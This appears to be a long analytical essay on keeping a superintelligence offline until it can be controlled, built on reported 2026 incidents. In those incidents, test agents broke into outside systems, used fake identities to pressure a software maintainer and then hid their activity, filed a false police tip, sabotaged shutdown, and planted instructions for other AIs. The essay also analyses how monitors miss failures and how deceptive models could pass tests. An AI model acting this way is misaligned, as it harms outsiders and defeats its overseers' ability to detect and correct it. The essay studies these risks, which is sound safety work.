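In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted instructions for other AI systems to find. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without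 specific instructions. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of these incidents.

The agents used the access they had, and none tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe no legitimate solution existed, which probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. But agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed the instruction.

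Anthropic's figures seem to support the opposite view. After its first review missed the January incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million it flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one for every 69 million transcripts searched.

The rate of bad runs was millions of times lower in Anthropic's collection than in AISI's test, but this doesn't show that Claude behaves that much better at Anthropic. Every agent in AISI's test had a cybersecurity task and an open connection. Anthropic's collection included non-cyber evaluations, training environments and the logs of helper agents, and most of these transcripts presumably gave the model no opportunity to attack an outside system. If only one transcript in a million had offered a comparable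 opportunity, there would have been 481 opportunities, and seven bad runs would be a rate of 1.5%. The true number of opportunities is unknown, so nobody can calculate the actual rate per opportunity.

The two organisations also counted different things. AISI included failed attempts and lesser actions, while Anthropic looked for cases about as severe as its known break-ins. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were less severe. AISI was able to have people read transcripts from 122 runs, but Anthropic had to rely on automated searches that may have missed some cases.

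AISI's 8.2% is also a flawed estimate of how often a model would misbehave. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and materials that an earlier agent had left on a public site. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained line of activity. The figure comes from two difficult tasks with filters off, and the rate could be much higher or lower under other conditions.

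### Small harms and assigned tasks

These incidents are arguably weak evidence for keeping a superintelligence offline. The testers had switched off safeguards that protect ordinary users, and the models were trying to complete their assigned tasks and did little damage. Anthropic says that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three July incidents. It also points out that cybersecurity tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times. This behaviour is therefore unusually likely to appear in such tests.

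The point about safeguards is good evidence that the public versions of these models are safer than the test versions. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, because its developers would presumably test it before release and might switch off its safeguards to measure what it could do. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the places where developers run models with fewer restrictions are less controlled than people had assumed, and the proposal for delay is mainly about those places. Filters against hacking also might not have stopped the false police tip, which involved no hacking.

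The models were not pursuing a secret goal. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reads both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents this way, and AISI thinks its agents' deception was a by-product of trying to solve the task. This should somewhat reassure anyone who expected an AI rebellion, but premise 2 requires only that a connected system could do harm at a distance, and a system can do that while carrying out an assigned task. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", presumably because a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want.

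The small amount of damage is harder to interpret because it partly reflects limits on what the models could do. Mythos 5 failed to get money, and the maintainer in the UK test saw through the agent's fake identities. In several of AISI's cases the agent nearly succeeded, and people's vigilance stopped it rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. A more capable agent might make the same error and do far more harm, because it would be better at persuading the maintainer, getting money or overcoming other obstacles.

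This reply assumes that errors do not become rarer as capability rises, but there is some evidence that they might become rarer. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also declined across Anthropic's released models. If expected harm is the chance of an error multiplied by the damage it does, a fall from 80% to 30% would reduce expected harm unless each error did at least about 2.7 times as much damage. A system that could complete plans at which current models nearly always fail might do more damage than that.

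But the 30% deserves little weight, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was a simulation. They might be more careful on the real internet, or they might convince themselves that it was a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. A superintelligence should be better than these models at telling the difference. That would prevent errors caused by confusing the two, but not necessarily the error Opus 4.7 made, since that model knew its target was real.

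The public record is also incomplete, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the company Manifold Security's list of 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Casar (2026) complained that the company had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to its transcripts.

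Even a complete record of incidents would leave most of the question about superintelligence unanswered. In the incidents that Anthropic and AISI have described, no model made itself rich, set up a copy of itself beyond its developers' reach or pursued a goal unrelated to its task. The incidents therefore cannot show that a superintelligence would do these things, or that the rest of the world would be unable to stop it. They also cannot show how much internet access adds, because no one ran the same models on the same tasks without it. They do show that current models can combine several of the channels, sometimes against people who have nothing to do with the task. A superintelligence would presumably be at least as able to do so, but the incidents give no basis for estimating how often it would choose to.

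## Why connection may be hard to undo

Connection could be hard to undo (premise 3). By the time anyone disconnects the AI, it may have changed other people's computers or spread information that nobody can take back. It may also have done damage that nobody discovers for months. People and companies may rely on it by then, so disconnecting it would itself cause harm.

All four problems can arise even with a system that lets its developers stop it. A system that resisted shutdown would make each problem worse and might also leave working copies of itself on outside machines. No model left such copies in the incidents that Anthropic and AISI have described.

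### Changes and copies on outside systems

A false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted during a test stayed in a website's records after the test ended. The Philadelphia police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it there, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). The same model also submitted 20 US visa applications through the State Department's website, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*. Officials can presumably delete such entries easily, but only once they know which ones are false.

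Deleting one file that an AI created is easy, but finding out what else it changed can take much longer. The Australian government service that OpenAI's agent hacked was a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes the email in which OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password and had created a small test file there. Services Australia took the portal offline, and its staff had to go through their logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described.

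Some changes are permanent unless the victim has prepared for them. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked can restore its deleted records only if it has a backup.

A copy of the AI would be harder to deal with than a stray file because it could keep acting. Suppose a system has left $n$ copies on rented or stolen machines, and investigators find and delete each one with probability $c$, independently of the others. The probability that they delete every copy is $c^n$. If $c$ is 95%, this is 36% for 20 copies and 0.6% for 100. The real odds might be better, since few data centres could run such a large model and investigators could search those first. They might also be worse, because a surviving copy could make more.

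This danger requires a system that can copy itself and tends to avoid shutdown. Windows Central's *Elon Musk "concerned" by ChatGPT ignoring 7 shutdown commands in a row* describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, but that falls far short of keeping itself running on a stranger's server.

### Information that nobody can recall

Developers can undo what an AI has learned from the internet more easily than what it has sent there. They can delete its notes and restore a version of the model that they saved before connecting it, but they cannot return the people and computers that received its data to their earlier state.

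Some leaks matter less because the owner can make the leaked information useless. Claude Mythos 5 sent a security company's credentials to a collection point it had set up, and the company can fix this by changing the credentials. No such fix exists for personal data such as a medical history. In the Medicare case, OpenAI says it found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

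Data exposure is also harder to undo when the data is posted publicly. Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk, but presumably to a test environment where Anthropic and its partner could delete it. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a repost and a weak source, mentions 53 user images that turned up on the open web, in its entry on OpenAI's disclosures of late September. If this is right, OpenAI could have the images taken down but could not know who had saved them. The formula for copies of an AI also applies to copies of a file, except that a file can spread without any AI trying to preserve it.

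### People and firms that come to depend on the system

A connected superintelligence might run a hospital's appointments or a bank's fraud checks. After a few years, the hospital and the bank might no longer employ anyone who could do the work without it. The developers could still switch the system off, but doing so would hurt many people.

Suppose that disconnecting the system would cause a loss $D$ and prevent a loss $L$ that otherwise happens with probability $p$. Disconnecting is worthwhile if $pL > D$. If $L$ is 200 and $D$ is 2, any chance of disaster above 1% justifies disconnecting. If dependence on the system has raised $D$ to 20, the chance must be above 10%. The developers might therefore keep the system connected despite evidence that would have persuaded them to disconnect it in its first month.

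This can happen even with a perfectly obedient system, because people's reliance on it depends on how useful it is. The events of 2026 offer only indirect evidence. OpenAI withdrew live access from training but left it in place for users, and Anthropic's October report announced no change to web access in its customer products, according to Search Engine Journal. The companies may have been reluctant to remove a feature that customers rely on. But released products also have safeguards that many of the tests lacked, which is reason enough to treat them differently.

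Developers also depend on the live web, to a lesser extent. Search Engine Journal notes that public web-search benchmarks, which developers use to compare models, run on the live internet by default. When Anthropic extended its cutoff to all internal evaluations, it dropped some public tests and took others offline. It announced this less than two weeks after discovering the false police tip, so this dependence evidently did not delay the cutoff for long.

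### Harm found too late

Disconnecting an AI can prevent only future harm, so it matters how soon somebody notices a problem. The table gives the dates for the main incidents of 2026. The Medicare dates are in Australian time, and the AISI dates come from Freedom Bunker.

| Incident | Act | Discovery | Notice | Act to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | Anthropic has told those affected but gives no date; public disclosure on 9 September | Unknown; discovery alone took at least six months |
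| Three Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | About three to four months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agent hacks the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Mid-July | Hugging Face noticed first | OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July | About a week |
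| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October (police) or 8 October (Anthropic) | 81 or 82 days |
| AISI's test agents act against outsiders | 25–28 July | No published date | Public report on 4 August | 7 to 10 days |
| OpenAI's agent questions an outside chatbot | 20 September | Monitor raised an alert during the run | Public disclosure by 25 September | About 5 days |

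Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives one more day for the Medicare case because it uses the American date for the hack and the Australian date for the email. The two dates for the police tip may refer to different contacts, since the police say, according to Freedom Bunker, that Anthropic notified them on 7 October and met them on 8 October.

In the Philadelphia case, finding the tip took 72 days and telling the police took another nine or ten. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had documented the hack within 54 days but took 29 more to email the agency. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the hack. Until then, others could still find the flaw the agent had used.

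Companies can shorten the second part of the delay by changing their procedures. In July, Anthropic notified the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents. OpenAI's reporting rules put cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", which Tom's Hardware attributes to security. Security may justify publishing late, since the details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it does not justify delaying a private warning to the owner.

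Discovery is harder to speed up because developers have so much to search. OpenAI found the Medicare hack in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Developers also can't rely on victims to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the break-ins. Australian government systems missed the Medicare breach, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigators to find out why, Cyprus Mail reports. But outside defences sometimes work. Hugging Face spotted its intruders, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour.

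A model's mistakes can also make its actions harder to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, an AI that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the record of the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was a simulation, the same reasoning that had allowed Mythos 5 to continue. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

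Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four break-in cases, so discovery can come late even when a model isn't trying to hide. A system that hid its actions might go undiscovered for years. The agent in AISI's test that edited its earlier activity did this to a small degree.

The delays in the table probably understate the problem, because the table includes only acts that someone has found. But several of the longest delays ended when the companies first searched their old transcripts thoroughly. Both companies have since expanded their monitoring, so they should find similar acts sooner. The expanded monitoring is less reassuring for a superintelligence, which might do things that the monitors were not built to recognise.

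### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

Developers have shown that they can withdraw access quickly. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, before it had identified all three incidents. OpenAI paused much of the work on its most capable models within days of the incident of 20 September. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. These cases count against any version of premise 3 in which developers are unwilling to disconnect their models.

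During the run on 20 September, a monitor detected that the agent had reached an outside chatbot, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

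In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central stop mechanism called Control Room, which the company says can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room gives each research job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. After a monitor or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room withdraws that permission and the engine refuses further requests.

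The 35-second delay comes from a caching layer, which presumably lets the engine reuse a recent response instead of querying Control Room every time. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The mechanism does not depend on the research job obeying a shutdown command. If Control Room stops working, the engine refuses all requests until Control Room is running again. The Insider reports that this rule already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI would extend it to other research within days.

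Control Room therefore makes it much easier to stop a model that runs on OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public models. Neither would help against a copy on someone else's computer, because the software there would not need OpenAI's permission to run. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also points out that there are no independent results on how well Control Room works under different conditions.

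The 35 seconds begin only when somebody, or a monitor, gives the instruction. The full time that a model has to do harm is

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}}.$$

Control Room shortens the last term. In the September case, this could have saved most of the two and a half hours if the reviewer had decided to stop the run. OpenAI also limits the second term by expecting its staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. But for the Philadelphia tip, the first term was 72 days, and Haiku had finished the task long before then, so it was too late to stop it.

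A fast agent can do a lot even in the 35 seconds between the order to stop and the last possible output. At its peak, the agent that attacked Perplexity sent roughly 62 requests a second. At that rate, it could send more than 2,100 requests in those 35 seconds.

Stopping a model can cut its plan short, but it also leaves the effects of its earlier actions for the victims to repair. If somebody had halted Mythos 5 just after it published its package on PyPI, the model could not have used the stolen credentials to enter the security company's database. But the 15 outside systems could still have installed and run the package, which was an ordinary program that did not need the model.

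A monitor that blocks an action before it happens avoids this problem. Anthropic now uses such monitors in most of its evaluations, and they blocked every case from its October report when the company tested them, according to Search Engine Journal. Anthropic already knew about those cases, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of harmful action.

### The value of waiting

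In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. Preserving the area now leaves the planner free to develop it later, but development can't be undone. When better information is on its way, keeping both choices open has a value of its own, which economists call option value (Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value"). A planner who ignores this value will develop the area too readily, even if the planner cares only about average results and not about risk.

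The same reasoning applies to connecting an AI. Suppose that there are two periods and that a connected system yields 10 in each of them if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case connecting it loses 200. The expected value of connecting now is

$$0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 200 = -2.$$

Never connecting it is worth 0, so if these were the only two choices, the developers should keep the system offline for good.

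Now suppose that the developers can spend the first period testing the system in isolation. The test catches a share $d$ of unsafe systems and raises no false alarms. The developers connect the system for the second period if it passes. A safe system then yields 10 rather than 20, and an unsafe one does harm only if the test misses it. Waiting is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1-d) \times 200 = 9 - 20(1-d).$$

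This is more than 0 only if $d$ is greater than 0.55. With a perfect test, waiting is worth 9, and a system that the developers should otherwise have kept offline for good becomes worth connecting if it passes. At $d = 0.55$, a system that passes has about a 4.8% chance (1 in 21) of being unsafe, down from 10% before the test. Connecting it for a single period then breaks even, because the gains of 10 from each of 20 safe systems equal the loss of 200 from one unsafe system.

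If the test is useless ($d = 0$), waiting and then connecting is worth −11, which is worse than connecting at once because the developers lose a period of benefits and face the same danger. They would do better never to connect the system. When $d$ is between 0.45 and 0.55, waiting is better than connecting now but worse than never connecting. Delay is worthwhile only if the developers learn enough from it to change their decision in the right cases.

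False alarms make the test less valuable. If it also rejects 20% of safe systems, the first term falls from 9 to 7.2, and $d$ must exceed 0.64. Developers could catch every unsafe system by rejecting everything, but then the test would be no better than a permanent ban.

In this example, whether to wait also depends on how much of the harm can be reversed. Suppose the developers could repair most of the damage, so that an unsafe system caused a loss of 50 instead of 200. Connecting now would be worth $18 - 5 = 13$, which is more than the 9 they could get by waiting for a perfect test. With these numbers, waiting can be the better choice only if the loss is greater than 90.

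The example leaves out losses that waiting may cause, such as a rival connecting its own system first. It also assumes the developers know how good their test is. Nobody has tried such a test on a superintelligence, so there is no measured value of $d$.

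## Whether control can be established before connection

Waiting is worthwhile only if developers can learn from isolated testing whether they control the system. This is premise 4, that developers can establish control better before connection than after it. Its truth depends on the meaning of "assured", which could refer to any of three quite different standards.

The strictest form of assurance is a mathematical proof that the system will stay under control. A statistical bound is weaker. Developers test the system many times and infer a limit on how often it could fail. The third form is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include proofs and test results, but somebody has to judge whether the whole argument is good enough.

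### Proof and the halting problem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that proof of control is impossible in general. Their paper is an early version of the study that the Max Planck Society summarised. Their argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

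Suppose a checker could always correctly determine whether a program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program that reads the text of any program, uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. It runs forever if the answer is "stops", and it stops if the answer is "runs forever". When this new program is given its own text, it stops only if the checker's answer is "runs forever". The checker is therefore wrong about at least one program, so no perfect checker can exist.

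Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program $R$ that takes in the state of the world $D$ and acts on the world through its output. To contain it, a controller must block $R$ whenever running it on $D$ would harm people, and allow it otherwise. The controller needs a function, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that always finishes and returns the correct result. The proof that this function cannot exist has four steps.

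1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then runs HarmHumans, a routine that is certain to harm people.
2. Running $T$ harms nobody, because $T$ has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm only if it reaches its second part, which happens only if $T$ stops.
3. Suppose that Harm exists, and ask it about HaltHarm. If it answers "yes", $T$ stops on $I$. If it answers "no", $T$ runs forever.
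4. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every program and every input. Nothing can do that, so Harm does not exist.

The result covers arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate any other program, that the state of the world can include any input to such a program, and that at least one of the operations available to the system harms people. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Superintelligence is itself such a property, so developers would have no general procedure for recognising it, and no certain way of knowing when the proposal for delay had begun to apply.

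The proof is valid, but it only rules out a checker that is right about every program and never declines to answer. Developers need to know about their particular system, and particular cases can be easy even when the general problem is impossible. For example, a program that prints one word and ends will clearly stop. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligence, but he grants that developers can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code and control it completely.

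Individual cases of an undecidable problem can still be settled, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues' paper now illustrates. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes the most symbols possible for a machine of its size before stopping. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, mathematicians believed that about 40 five-state machines would never stop, but nobody had proved it. In 2024, volunteers in an online project called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state machines, using separate proofs for the hardest ones.

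Engineers use formal verification to prove that a program has a desired property. Alfonseca and colleagues mention its use in train scheduling, but argue that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a general-purpose programming language and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, since a verifiable program that only prints one word could be written in the same language. The point about input is much stronger. To prove that a system will not harm people, somebody would have to define harm precisely and model how people, markets and other computers would respond to everything the system does. Nobody has such a definition or model, and a solution to the halting problem would not provide either.

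Developers could try to prove something narrower than harmlessness, since the proposal requires only control, and control depends partly on simple software. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, makes the inference engine reject a research job that has lost its permission. Someone might be able to verify a mechanism like that, and the proof would hold however intelligent the model was, provided all of the model's output passed through the engine. The proof would not cover a copy of the model on another company's computer, or a person whom the model had persuaded to restore the job's permission.

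Developers can also refuse programs that they can't show to be safe. Alfonseca and colleagues count a superintelligence as containable only if the controller blocks everything harmful and allows everything harmless. Computability theory does not rule out a controller that searches for a proof of safety for one day and refuses permission if it finds none. If the definition of harm was right, this controller would never approve a harmful program, but it would refuse some harmless ones. The system could find the proofs itself and submit one with each program, because checking a finished proof is routine. The developers would then have to trust the checker and the definition, but not the system. It is uncertain whether such a strict controller would ever approve anything useful.

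Another of Yampolskiy's arguments does not depend on the halting problem. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), he and Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, say that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain its choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. They think people could predict its choices only if they were as intelligent as it is.

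But people can often predict the limits of behaviour they cannot predict in detail. A beginner cannot predict a chess grandmaster's next move, but knows that each bishop will stay on squares of one colour. Developers likewise know that a system cannot send data through a cable they have removed, whatever it is planning. This answers Hunt and Yampolskiy only where hardware or simple software sets the limit. If the limit depends on a supervisor's judgement, developers would have to predict what a superintelligence could talk the supervisor into.

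Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee of safety. People trust their phones because phones have worked without catastrophe so far. The researchers doubt, partly for statistical reasons, that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

### How much a clean test record is worth

Suppose that each run of a system fails with probability $p$, and that developers observe $n$ independent runs without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5%:

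$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and therefore

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than $3/n$, $n$ runs without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. The table applies the rule to a system that will perform a million runs per day once connected.

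| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 33 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3 a day |
| 1.1 billion | 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

Ten thousand runs without a failure are still consistent with up to 300 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but the runs can't establish that.

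To limit failures to one per year on average, developers need three years' worth of runs without a failure. The same ratio holds for any period, so a developer willing to accept one disaster a century would need three centuries' worth, which would take a year at 300 times the pace of normal use. This might be possible for a chatbot that answers short questions, but it would be extremely expensive for an agent that works on each task for days.

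The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test had far fewer runs than this. Five of its seven models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. If the runs were independent and the five models equally reliable, their failure rate could still be as high as 6.6%. (This uses the exact formula because the approximation is rough for small $n$.) GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in about 3% of its runs, so the clean results do not show that the five models behave better than Sol. Each of the five had about nine runs on average, and nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

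The rule also assumes that developers notice every failure. If they notice only a share $s$ of failures, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. If monitors caught one failure in ten, 10,000 apparently clean runs would be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day. Developers can estimate $s$ by testing a monitor on records of known failures, as Anthropic did with the PyPI incident, but it is harder to estimate for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

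Another problem is that test results from copies of the same model are not independent, because the copies have the same training and probably many of the same flaws. If ten thousand copies all avoid harm for the same accidental reason, such as a missing tool, the developers have in effect only one observation. More varied tests would help, but people have to think of the variations.

### Why good behaviour offline may not last

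The rule of three applies to the connected system only if the tests resemble connected use, but isolated tests leave out many real opportunities to do harm. For example, a simulated shop with simulated customers won't have every odd customer, broken form and insecure server that the system will encounter online.

Tests may also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, during limited use by staff, failed in new ways that evaluations before deployment had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Better scores on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. OpenAI concludes that evaluations are most useful when they match the kind and length of tasks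 a model does in deployment.

People can easily underestimate how much a task's length raises the risk of harm. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step. Its chance of doing harm is about 0.2% in a 20-step test and about 18% in a 2,000-step task, even though the risk per step is the same. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to meet an obstacle and keep trying to get round it.

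OpenAI's experience counts against the strongest form of premise 4, in which isolated testing finds everything developers need to know. It counts less against the weaker form, because the new evaluations worked once somebody had written them. Longer and more varied tests might therefore have found the failures earlier. But a superintelligence could fail in ways that are much harder to imagine, and testers would then have no known examples to base their tests on.

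All this assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as it would outside one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a possibility he calls the treacherous turn. A system whose aims conflict with its developers' behaves well while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it pursues its own aims. This requires only an aim that its developers would oppose, some understanding of its situation, and the ability to plan ahead.

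Delaying connection is particularly vulnerable to deception because developers would connect the system as a reward for good behaviour. A treacherous system would have a strong reason to behave well until it was connected, and the connection might then give it enough power to turn on them.

More testing does not help, because a safe system and a treacherous one produce the same results. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, and that an unsafe system passes the tests with probability $u$, while safe systems always pass. The probability that a system is unsafe after it passes is

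$$\frac{0.1u}{0.1u + 0.9}.$$

If unsafe systems are merely careless, $u$, the probability that an unsafe system passes the tests, falls as the tests become longer and more varied. With a 10% prior chance that a system is unsafe and $u = 0.1$, a system that passes has about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If unsafe systems are treacherous and competent, $u$ stays at 1, and the chance is still 10% after a million clean runs.

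A mixture of careless and treacherous systems could undermine the case for waiting. In the example of option value, waiting was better than never connecting only if the test caught more than 55% of unsafe systems. Suppose that half of the unsafe systems are careless and the test catches 90% of them, while the other half are treacherous and all pass. The test then catches 45% of unsafe systems overall, which is below the 55% threshold.

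Nobody has shown that any current model is waiting for such a moment, but models do sometimes behave differently when they think a situation is unreal. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it had decided they were simulated. A model like this would behave worse in a test than it would if it knew its targets were real, which is the reverse of what a treacherous system would do. Developers would misjudge either system if they assumed it behaved the same way everywhere.

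Tests catch some deception. According to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had done. This is mildly encouraging because, if deception takes practice, developers might see clumsy attempts from weaker systems before any system can deceive them reliably. But training against those attempts might produce a system that deceives more skilfully, and the developers' tests could not easily distinguish it from an honest one.

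It may be better to look for a treacherous plan than to wait for the system to act on it. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it might find such a plan while the system is still behaving perfectly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that omits it.

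This method may be least reliable for a superintelligence. After OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that frontier models are already becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's leaders have found the same trend. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants the criteria for crossing the first of its proposed capability thresholds to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

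### Safety cases and who judges them

A safety case can take account of these weaknesses because it does not require certainty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. Developers could meet this standard without a proof, but someone would first have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

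On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a plan for its own use of such arguments. OpenAI proposes that developers be required to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

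The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI has therefore not offered them as a test for connecting a superintelligence to the internet, but they show what one developer thinks it should argue and who it would ask to judge the argument.

The case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, gives the fullest account of the details. For alignment, developers review the training data, partly by hand, and use agents to find and repair faulty tasks. A faulty task can teach a model to cheat, for instance by rewarding a program that passes the checks without doing the work. Developers also track whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour, with thresholds at which training must stop. According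 to The Indian Express, the automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought. This is presumably because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to hide its plans.

To contain the model, developers secure both the isolated environment and the research computers that run it, and have models from the training run attack both to find gaps. The attacks also cover every service the model could reach, including the stored copy of the web. Developers also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators can trust the records later.

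Monitoring has to catch a high proportion of the kinds of misconduct developers already know about. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically. This rule would not have paused the run of 20 September, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert and the delay came afterwards.

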